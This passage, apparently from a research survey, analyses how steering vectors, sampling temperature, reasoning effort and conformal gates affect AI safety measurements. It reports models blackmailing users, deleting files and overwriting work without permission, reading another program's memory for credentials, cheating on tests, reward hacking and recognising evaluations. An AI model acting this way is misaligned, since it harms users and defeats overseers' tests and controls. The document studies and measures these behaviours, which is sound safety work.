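A causal graph can represent this by letting blackmail depend on both a motive and a plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a motive is 25% without steering, 50% at +0.025 and 100% at +0.1, while the chance of a workable plan is 90%, 80% and 10%. If blackmail requires both, multiplying these chances gives rates of 22.5%, 40% and 10%. The blackmail rate rises and then falls, even though a motive only becomes more likely and a workable plan only becomes less likely.

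Strong steering against calm had a similar result. At −0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, which the graders didn't count as blackmail because the email made no threat. The model also did this in some unsteered runs, which tended to have low activation along the "calm" vector. The blackmail rate therefore understated the harm when the model was least calm, and counting any misuse of the secret would have produced a different curve.

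Steering towards the "happy" and "sad" vectors each reduced blackmail, while steering against "nervous" increased it, so whether an emotion is pleasant does not by itself determine its effect on risk. The transcripts from steering against "nervous" showed confident reasoning with few moral reservations. If nervousness contributes to hesitation, removing it should weaken the deliberation path, although the experiment did not measure deliberation separately.

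Outside these tests, steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and steering against them made it harsher. In one test, a user claimed to paint events before they happened. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. With "loving" at +0.1, the model encouraged the belief, and with "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user and insisted on an immediate visit to a psychiatrist. A developer who raised "calm" to prevent blackmail would also have to check how the model responds to delusions.

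### Positive emotions and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published five days after the emotion study, reported results that pointed the other way. It is the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company gave only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The experiments used an earlier version of this model in which destructive actions were more common.

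Anthropic studied sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, where the model had done something hard to reverse without proper permission. For example, it had deleted files the user had not asked it to delete, overwritten another developer's work, or changed a live database in response to a question about it. The researchers cut each record just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. They measured how often it wrote out further reasoning and how often it took a destructive action.

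Steering with emotion vectors and persona vectors had these effects:

| Vectors added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | less | more |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | more | fewer |
| Careful character traits, such as "cautious" and "analytical" | more | fewer |

The system card shows the sizes of these effects in a bar chart, without giving the rates. Anthropic calls the emotion results somewhat unexpected and tentatively suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative emotions and careful traits lead it to stop and consider the risk.

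In the blackmail scenario, the danger came from a goal under threat, so less urgency helped. In the programming sessions, the system treated obstacles as something to push through. Pausing was the main protection against this, and a setting that removed tension also removed the pause. This is the deliberation path in the toy model.

The two studies used different models, hazards and vectors ("peaceful" and "relaxed" are similar to "calm" but not identical), so the contrast between them is not a controlled demonstration that one setting reverses its effect. Anthropic also tried many vectors, reported the groups that had reliable effects, and chose sessions in which the model had already behaved destructively, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary sessions. A direct test would steer one model with one vector at the same strengths in both kinds of situation.

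Evidence from unsteered runs makes the contrast more credible. In Mythos Preview, positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, before destructive actions than before harmless continuations of similar programming sessions. But when Mythos Preview repeatedly failed a task in testing, activation associated with desperation built up, then dropped once the model cheated on the test. This suggests that a developer who increased activation of calm to prevent cheating could make destructive actions more likely, although the evidence on cheating is only a correlation.

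Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features (directions in the activations, explained below) often changed during the later stages of training. Two versions of the same model can therefore need different settings, even when they share most of their training.

### A warning signal that also carries the idea

The system card includes a case where pushing in either direction along a vector reduced the hazard. The vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features. Researchers name each feature after the texts on which it is most active, and they named this one "unsafe and risky code".

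In the session that Anthropic studied, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to read them from the memory of another running program. The "unsafe and risky code" feature was active on and off throughout and strongest when the model suggested reading the memory.

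Adding the feature and subtracting it both reduced the model's search for credentials, although adding it might be expected to make the search more likely. With negative steering, the model worked on the task by ordinary means and did not look for credentials. With moderate positive steering, it stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

Testing only the two ends of an interval can miss risky behaviour between them. In this case, both ends gave a low rate of credential searches, while the unsteered model between them had a higher rate. Of the two settings that looked safe, only negative steering let the model continue with the work.

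In some other situations, moderate positive steering raised the rate of misconduct before refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action, which can make the idea more prominent, and a sense that the action is bad, which can trigger a refusal. Above a certain strength, the second effect outweighs the first. The situation determines whether there is a dangerous range of strengths and how wide it is.

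To check this explanation, Anthropic compared the feature with its emotion vectors. The ten most similar vectors all represented intense, unpleasant emotions. The three closest were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. These similarities are weak, since each vector accounts for only about 1.7% of the feature's squared length. The observed refusals are stronger evidence for the blocking path than the resemblance to disgust.

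### Many vectors can produce the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that outputs can't establish whether a vector called "calm" corresponds to calm in the model's own computation, as the discussion so far has assumed. They prove that, under certain assumptions, steering vectors are not identifiable, meaning that the available observations leave more than one possible value for a vector.

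The proof concerns small pushes. Let J be a matrix that gives the change in each token's score for a small change in each number of the activation. If o is the list of scores without steering, the steered scores are approximately

o + c × Jv

Now let v₀ be a direction that doesn't affect the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then, for any number β,

J(v + βv₀) = Jv + βJv₀ = Jv

Each β gives another vector with the same effect on the scores. There are infinitely many of these vectors, and they can point in very different directions. No experiment that observes only outputs can determine which of them, if any, the model uses to represent the concept.

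Two vectors that seem to have the same effect can have different effects when the push is large or the prompt changes. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, a and b, and that the model's output is a + b². Near (0, 0), a small change in b has almost no effect, so the vectors v = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) seem interchangeable. Farther from (0, 0), the b² term can make their effects differ.

| Starting activation | c | Change in output with v | Change in output with v′ |
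|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A developer who compared the two vectors at low strength on the first kind of prompt would have no reason to prefer either. At higher strength, or on the second kind of prompt, v′ has about three times the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof covers only the approximation for small pushes. It also assumes that v₀ has no effect on any prompt, even though J differs from prompt to prompt, and it is hard to know whether a real model has such a direction.

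Researchers tested whether adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changes its effect on the target trait. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and scored the outputs for each trait with classifiers. The scores differed from those with the original vectors by an average of 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, below the 0.2 they treated as negligible. However, the added direction had length 1, and average-difference vectors can be much longer than that. If these vectors were, the test changed them only slightly.

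Another test compared the average-difference vector with one built from the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The difference could be small because neither vector had much effect.

The most informative check compared the next-token scores directly, this time with a perpendicular direction as long as v. Adding that direction changed the scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering with v had on Qwen, and by 54% to 84% as much on Llama, whereas a direction with no effect would have left them unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with an unrelated random vector of the same length changed the scores even more. On Qwen, the change from the perpendicular direction was 0.67 to 0.73 times as large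 as the change from this replacement. But the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction, because two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart.

The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the proof does. Many vectors can shift a measured trait by a similar amount without having the same effect on the model's output as a whole. This is more troubling for safety, because vectors that match only on formality or politeness may still have different rows in the cross-effect matrix, and a trait score can't show which one weakens refusals. If the vectors were exactly equivalent, their side effects would be identical and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

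Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional". Their result concerns what we can learn about the model from a successful steering vector, and they don't conclude that steering fails.

### Controlling a behaviour does not identify its cause

A vector can be a reliable control without being the cause of the behaviour in unsteered use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about interpretability, the field that tries to explain models from their internal workings. They use a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence for one level does not settle the next. Applied to the blackmail tests, the questions are:

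1. Association: is activation along the "desperate" vector higher in the cases with more blackmail?
2. Intervention: does adding the vector change the rate of blackmail?
3. Counterfactual: in this particular case of blackmail, would the model have behaved differently if the activation had been lower?

Sofroniew and colleagues found that prompts that produced more blackmail had higher "desperate" activation, and that steering changed the blackmail rate. It is much harder to tell whether desperation caused the blackmail in a particular case. An increase from 22% to 72% shows that steering changes many outcomes, but not which ones. It also doesn't show that desperation caused the blackmail in the original 22%, because a behaviour can have several sufficient causes. Sofroniew and colleagues make the related point that emotion representations are one factor among many.

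Joshi and colleagues apply the distinction to steering. If behaviour varies with c, the vector can be used to control that behaviour. But saying that the model represents honesty or calm along that vector implies that the model uses this variable in its ordinary computation. The vector may instead combine several concepts, be one of many vectors that would have the same effect, or change behaviour through a path that unsteered activations never take.

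The gap between evidence and wording seems common. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable experiments.

Joshi and colleagues name several kinds of evidence that would help to close the gap. Applied to the "calm" vector, the tests would include:

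- Transfer: the vector has the predicted effect on new kinds of tasks, including tasks unlike those that supplied the training examples.
- Specificity: the vector changes calm and its expected consequences but not unrelated behaviours.
- Necessity: removing the model's own variation along the vector removes the behaviour. Subtracting a fixed amount is a weaker test because it can push activations outside their normal range.
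- Composition: the effect remains predictable when researchers also intervene on other parts of the computation, such as deliberation.

The emotion experiments partly meet some of these standards. The vector came from stories but affected both blackmail and programming, which is a form of transfer. It also affected sycophancy, which makes its specificity doubtful unless sycophancy is an expected consequence of calm. To test the proposed deliberation path in Mythos Preview, researchers would need to steer towards "peaceful" while keeping the amount of written reasoning fixed. If destructive actions still rose, less deliberation could not fully explain the increase.

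A correct causal graph would let a developer predict the effects of steering in situations where nobody had tested it. The theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting applies in another is called transportability. In the toy model, suppose that calm changes urgency by −0.6 and deliberation by −0.4 in every situation. A developer who measured u = 0.5 and w = 0.5 in a new situation could then predict a total effect of −0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1 without running a new steering experiment. If calm's effects on urgency and deliberation also varied between situations, the prediction would fail.

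### Can a control be useful without a causal explanation?

Joshi and colleagues discuss an argument by Nanda and others (2025) that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their success on practical tasks, chosen so that success would advance a larger goal. On this view, a developer who wants less blackmail can use a setting that lowers its rate in suitable tests without causing other harm, even if nobody has proved that the vector is the model's own variable for calm.

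Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real one. They point to probes and steering vectors that worked in development but became unreliable when the kind of input changed. A causal account is meant to predict which change would cause the failure.

Which side is right depends on how closely the tests match actual use. If a model sorts the same kind of customer messages every day, a developer can test it on a fresh sample of those messages. The curve measures the parameter's total effect in the relevant situations, so a wrong theory about what causes that effect does no harm as long as the messages don't change. An agent with access to files and databases meets situations that no test suite lists in advance, so the developer has to extrapolate. Even if a single vector passes every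 blackmail test, that is weak evidence about its effect on routine programming, as the Mythos Preview results suggest.

A developer can also act on a partial causal explanation. Anthropic's evidence that deliberation reduces destructive actions is a reason to include tests where the model can act without pausing, even if it remains uncertain how positive emotion leads to haste. It is also a reason to try a "cautious" vector before a "peaceful" one on programming agents, though the cautious vector would still need its own tests on blackmail and sycophancy.

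### When the model recognises the test

Test conditions can affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail tests on an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as an evaluation so often that it almost never blackmailed anyone. With a rate close to zero even without steering, tests on the final version could not have shown whether steering towards calm reduced blackmail. The low rate would also have been weak evidence of how the model behaves in a situation it takes to be real.

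Anthropic steered an earlier version of Mythos Preview against three vectors linked to recognising tests and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour in automated audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Random control vectors had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance, so steering in general probably did not cause the increase.

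Recognition was also more common in tests than in real work. Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in the automated audits, usually without any mention in the text, but in only seven of about 2,700 turns (about 0.3%) across 465 internal Claude Code sessions. Both figures are approximate because they rely on a language model's descriptions of activations, which can include invented details.

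Steering may distort a dose-response curve by changing how often the model recognises that it is being tested. If a "calm" vector made recognition more likely, the hazard would fall in the laboratory but might not fall in use. The developer would need to measure both the hazard and the rate of recognition at every value of c.

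## Sampling temperature

Temperature affects only how the model picks each token from its scores, so it acts later than a steering vector and leaves the weights and activations unchanged. Developers raise it mainly to get more varied text, but it also affects safety, because a model samples the words of a refusal in the same way as any others.

### How temperature changes the odds

At temperature T, softmax divides every score by T:

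p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The odds of one token against another are exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. A low T magnifies score differences, so the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token. A high T makes the probabilities more equal, but the ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Engineers write this as T = 0, although the formula is undefined there.

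Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request in only two ways, refusing (score 4) or complying (score 0). The last column of the table reverses the two scores.

| T | Chance of complying | At least one compliance in ten samples | Chance of complying, scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 17% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 72% | 88% |

Lowering T strengthens whatever preference the model already has, and raising T weakens it, whether or not the preferred response is harmful. If safety training failed on some request, so that complying scores higher than refusing, lowering T makes compliance nearly certain. One value of T can therefore lower the hazard on some requests while raising it on others, so a developer who looked only at the second column would wrongly conclude that a low temperature is safe.

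Real vocabularies also contain thousands of tokens that make no sense as the start of a response. Suppose refusing scores 4, complying scores 2, and each of 1,000 meaningless openings scores −6.

| T | Refuses | Complies | Writes nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 4.5% | 83.1% |

As the temperature T increases, compliance rises and then falls, but it falls because the model stops working. To prevent this breakdown, developers usually cut off the unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The effect of a given T therefore also depends on k or p.

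### Why one sample is not enough

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary by chance. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting values for the random-number generator) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

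A request flipped if its 20 replies did not all get the same label. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests flipped. The table shows the share that flipped among the five replies at a single temperature.

| T | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
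| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, so the first row ought to be zero. Larsen attributes most of the difference to rounding on graphics processors, which can vary between runs and change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Qwen 2.5 wrote identical text in all five greedy runs for only 17.6% of requests. The judge also added noise, since at least nine of the 81 requests that flipped on Qwen 2.5 at T = 0 had five identical replies.

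Many flips were also mild, between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the overall flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, while the 15 requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. This fits the two-opening example, in which temperature matters most when the scores are close.

Safety benchmarks often use one reply per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies in 98.7% of cases at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the single reply is one of the five that determine the majority. Larsen recommends at least three replies per request, and more at high temperatures. A developer who tests with greedy decoding and then runs the product at T = 1 will miss most of this variation.

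Even a reliable majority label can miss the risk that a user who keeps trying will get a compliant reply. In the two-opening example at T = 1, the majority of ten replies would almost certainly be refusals, but there is still a 17% chance that at least one complies. Larsen found at least one full compliance in 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total. He estimated that a user would need two attempts for the median one, which corresponds to compliance in about half of all replies, so in many of these cases the model complied often.

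Average compliance suggested the opposite, since it was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1, where the verdicts were least stable. Larsen suspects that some replies at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone, as in the example with meaningless openings.

### How refusals weaken as temperature rises

Other experiments confirm that the effect depends on the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7 on 440 unsafe instructions. Models based on Llama-3.2-1B always fulfilled more of them on average at T = 0.7, though the results of individual fine-tuning runs overlapped. For models based on Mistral-7B, temperature made no visible difference.

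The effect can be much larger when models act as agents. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) reports that changing temperature alone moved the violation rate by up to 48 percentage points. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate rose from 5.3% to 53.3%, then fell as T increased further. At every temperature, three other models stayed near zero and a Mistral model committed violations. A strong enough preference for one option would explain the flat curves. If the scores in the two-opening example differed by 15 instead of 4, compliance would still be below 0.1% at T = 2.

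In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the high temperatures that developers use for creative writing. They gave seven openly available models 2,650 prompts, about half of which the models should refuse. They recorded each model's greedy reply, then sampled ten replies at each of three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether a reply was a refusal, and a separate check removed incoherent text.

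At T = 2, an average of 91.9% of the replies to prompts refused under greedy decoding were still coherent refusals. The table shows how often at least one of the ten replies was a coherent non-refusal. The last column adds the method described below.

| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 2, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
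| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The rates rise with each increase in temperature tested on every model, probably because the researchers were careful about how they cut off unlikely tokens. With its default top-p of 0.9, Llama wrote incoherent text in 99.97% of pilot replies at T = 2, so they had to switch it to another truncation rule.

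Non-refusals cluster on certain prompts. If each reply had the same 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, ten replies would include at least one non-refusal for 57% of prompts, but the measured average is 23%. Incoherent replies, which the table doesn't count, explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that the models refuse some prompts much less consistently than others.

### Restoring the refusals

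Howard and colleagues' method keeps the high temperature but first starts a reply with greedy decoding and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the method discards it and samples a new reply from the prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching until the reply ends or reaches the length limit, the user gets the greedy refusal.

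The check adds little delay because refusals are so uniform. Qwen2.5 began 87 of its 91 refusals on one set of harmful prompts with "I'm sorry, but I". A few tokens are therefore usually enough to identify a refusal, and the method increased the median response time by only 2.2% to 4.3% on prompts that the model answers. At T = 2, it raised the share of coherent refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that a model had answered under greedy decoding still got ordinary high-temperature sampling, so the method hardly affected the variety of its answers.

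The list of openings is the weakest part of the method. The gate failed to recognise 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, which explains why that model has the highest rate in the last column. The judges may also have counted slightly too many replies as refusals. Three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and the judges disagreed with the human majority on five, each time calling the reply a refusal when the majority did not.

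A non-refusal isn't always harmful, so Howard and colleagues also sampled replies to prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At T = 2, only 0.72% to 1.40% of these replies were harmful, depending on the model. High temperature seems to produce harmful replies mostly by weakening refusals, and rarely by turning harmless answers into harmful ones.

The gate can't improve on the model's greedy behaviour. In the two-opening example with the scores reversed, the greedy reply complies, so the gate doesn't intervene and the model complies in 88% of samples at T = 2. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Howard and colleagues acknowledge both limits and rely on safety training or a separate filter to determine which requests the model refuses.

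### Is temperature the right number to tune?

Temperature is one of several generation settings, and a search over all of them can test whether it deserves the attention. d'Aloisio, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, ran such a search on Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model. They varied six things at once:

- temperature, from 0.2 to 1
- top-p
- top-k
- maximum reply length
- the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), with three versions that ask for safe behaviour
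- the repetition penalty, from 0 to 2, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely if it is above 1 and more likely if it is below 1

An evolutionary algorithm started with 20 combinations of settings and improved them over 15 generations. For each combination, the model wrote five replies to a harmful request. A classifier estimated the share of harmful replies, and another model scored how closely each reply related to the request. The search significantly reduced harmful replies and raised relevance compared with the default settings.

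The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict both scores from the settings. The repetition penalty was the most important predictor of each, ahead of temperature. In the best combinations, the penalty was always below 1, which makes repetition more likely.

This result may reflect the measurements more than safety. The classifier counts a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant and useful, so useless, repetitive text counts as harmless. A reply that echoes the request could also score well on relevance. The range for the repetition penalty includes values extreme enough to ruin the text, whereas the range for temperature stops at 1, so temperature has less chance to affect the results.

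The evidence is also limited, because d'Aloisio and colleagues ran the search on only two requests and scored the winning combinations on those same requests. With five replies per combination, some probably won by chance. Still, the search shows that a developer who tunes only temperature may be leaving a more influential setting unchanged.

### Reasoning effort

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much of it they write. This setting, called reasoning effort, is either a level such as "low" or "high" or a limit on the number of tokens. More reasoning may seem likely to make a model behave better.

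Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested how sampling temperature affects reward hacking. They built eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the instruction file was empty, and the model could invent an answer that passed the automatic check. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

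Researchers ran six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at low and high reasoning effort. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. All six models exploited the tasks more often at high effort. If effort made no difference and the models were independent, the chance of six increases would be 1 in 64. However, the error bars overlapped for three of the models, and the researchers call the effect weak.

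The average also combines opposite effects. Every model had at least one task on which more effort reduced reward hacking. In the sales task, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so their rates fell and then rose as reasoning increased. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had suggested in advance that reasoning could give a model a chance to reconsider if it exploits a task on impulse, but could help it find the exploit if it does so deliberately.

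Reasoning effort can have a larger effect on other hazards, and in the opposite direction. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), the share of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. In a preliminary experiment with only ten trials per condition, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that an instruction to pursue profit increased o4-mini's permissive decisions by about 20 points at low and default effort, but by only 3 points at high effort. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more inclination towards self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

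A medium setting can also be best. *RT-Safe* (2026) tests agents that must act in real time. One model, Sol, averaged 36.8 collisions at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at its highest tested setting.

Longer reasoning may also change a model's behaviour less than one might expect. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning already closely predict whether its final answer will be a refusal. The study covered moderately sized open models and requests that were plainly harmful or benign. Reasoning may matter more when the danger becomes apparent only as the model works through the task.

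## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

Developers usually set a temperature or steering strength by trying several values and looking at the results. But they can calculate a gate's threshold τ from labelled examples using conformal risk control, a method with a proven limit on the average rate of harm. The limit holds for any risk score, though a poor score leads to a stricter threshold and more blocked actions.

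### Calculating the threshold

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends an older method for attaching error rates to a model's predictions. To apply the new method to an agent, a developer collects a calibration set of n actions the agent has proposed. A person records whether each action is harmful, and a risk model gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the risk budget α, the average rate of harm it will accept.

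The gate executes an action if its score is at most τ. Let H(τ) be the number of harmful calibration cases that the gate would have executed. The developer chooses the largest τ for which

(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The next action has no label yet, so the added 1 counts it as the worst case, a harmful action that goes ahead.

With n = 499 and α = 1%, H(τ) + 1 can be at most 5, so the gate may execute at most four of the harmful calibration cases. Suppose scores have two decimal places and the five lowest among those cases are 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.36.

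| τ | Harmful cases executed | (H + 1)/500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.6% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.36 | 5 | 1.2% |

The developer therefore sets τ to 0.35. The scores of harmless actions don't enter the calculation, so nothing limits how many of them the gate blocks.

The left side is at least 1/(n + 1), even if no harmful case gets through, so a budget of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases. With 98, the left side is at least 1.01%, so the gate has to block everything, even if the risk model separates harmful from harmless actions perfectly.

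A small rate can still mean many harmful actions. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, a budget of 1% permits about 100 harmful ones a day on average. Reducing that to one a day requires α = 0.01% and at least 9,999 labelled cases.

### Why the limit holds

The proof compares τ with a threshold that nobody could calculate in practice, because it depends on the label and score of the next action. This second threshold, τ*, is the largest at which harmful executed cases make up at most a share α of all n + 1 cases.

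1. The chosen τ is never above τ*. At τ, at most H(τ) + 1 of the n + 1 cases are harmful and executed, which is a share of at most α. So τ meets the condition that defines τ*, and τ* is the largest value that does.
2. Raising a threshold never blocks an action that was going ahead before. If the next action is harmful and gets through at τ, it also gets through at τ*. The chance of harm at τ is therefore no higher than at τ*.
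3. The value of τ* depends on the n + 1 cases as a group and not on which of them comes last. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution, the next action is equally likely to be any of them. Its chance of being harmful and executed at τ* is then the share in the group, which is at most α.

The second step needs a monotone loss. Here the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and executed, and 0 otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can rise and fall as the parameter changes, the same rule can exceed the budget by almost any margin. The rule would therefore give no protection for a steering coefficient with a curve like the one for anger and blackmail. Their repair replaces each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The repaired rule is safe but can be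 very strict.

The actual risk is usually close to the limit. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a threshold for marking the pixels of gut polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration and 781 test images, the average share missed was 9.87%.

### Guarding an agent that operates a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone. Before each step, a risk model called the Guardian scores the proposed action, given the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history, so it can score "Cancel" and "Confirm Transfer" differently on the same screen. The system fixes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't replace the goal.

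If the score is above τ, a second model, the Diagnostician, explains the risk and chooses whether to ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort the task.

With a budget of 5%, the rule set τ to 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the gate executed 89.95% of all steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both harmful and executed. Fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 executed fewer steps and less harm:

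| τ | Steps executed | Harmful steps executed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.77% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 89.02% | 1.86% |
| 0.952 (from the rule) | 89.95% | 2.42% |

Feng and colleagues present the last row as the best operating point because it executes the most steps within the budget. But raising τ from 0.9 to 0.952 added only ten executed steps, six of them harmful. The rule selects the most permissive threshold within the budget, even if the extra steps aren't worth the added harm. A developer can choose a lower τ and keep the guarantee.

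In another ablation, which tested the Diagnostician, executed harm at the same threshold was 5.67%, over the budget, and more steps were executed (93.30%). This is probably because the figures include actions that the Diagnostician let through after the Guardian had blocked them. If so, the calibration did not cover those actions, because the proof applies only to what the threshold lets through.

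The researchers also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. The table gives results on the harmful tasks, and then the number of ordinary tasks each system finished in a separate benchmark, AndroidWorld. In these tests, CORA guards the agent AutoGLM.

| System | Harmful steps executed | Steps executed | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.5% | 11 of 20 |
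| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.6% | 4 of 20 |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.4% | 6 of 20 |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.37% | 79.8% | 8 of 20 |

The harm rate with CORA is within a 5% budget but higher than with AutoGLM alone. Feng and colleagues emphasise the third column, which they call goal achievement but define as the share of steps executed. The rows are hard to compare because a gate can only block steps, yet the guarded agent executed far more of them than the unguarded one. Adding a keyword filter to AutoGLM also raised its harm rate from 3.58% to 24.37%, which a filter can't do if the agent proposes the same steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that CORA made this agent safer.

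In the test, the guarded agent completed two more tasks than the unguarded one, but a difference of two in 20 could easily be chance. The Diagnostician stepped in far more often in the harmful tasks (19.23% of steps) than in the harmless ones (0.42%), as it should.

### Harm among the actions that go ahead

The rule limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, not as a share of executed ones. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions and the gate allows 2,000 of them to be executed, a budget of 1% permits 100 harmful actions, which is 5% of those executed. Feng and colleagues overlook this difference when they write that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones.

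The difference can be large, as it is for Bayat and Jungers' robot controllers. They used 300 calibration cases to find the smallest k that meets the budget, where k is the number of rival readings a controller must satisfy. A violation occurs when the software issues a controller without logical assurance that it does what the user intended.

| Budget α | k | Controllers issued | Violations, share of all instructions |
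|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 3 | 84.55% | 13.49% |
| 20% | not shown here | 86.33% | 16.40% |
| 25% | not shown here | 89.54% | 22.89% |

With a 15% budget, about 16% of the issued controllers were violations (13.49 divided by 84.55). No k met a 10% budget, so the software refused every instruction, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

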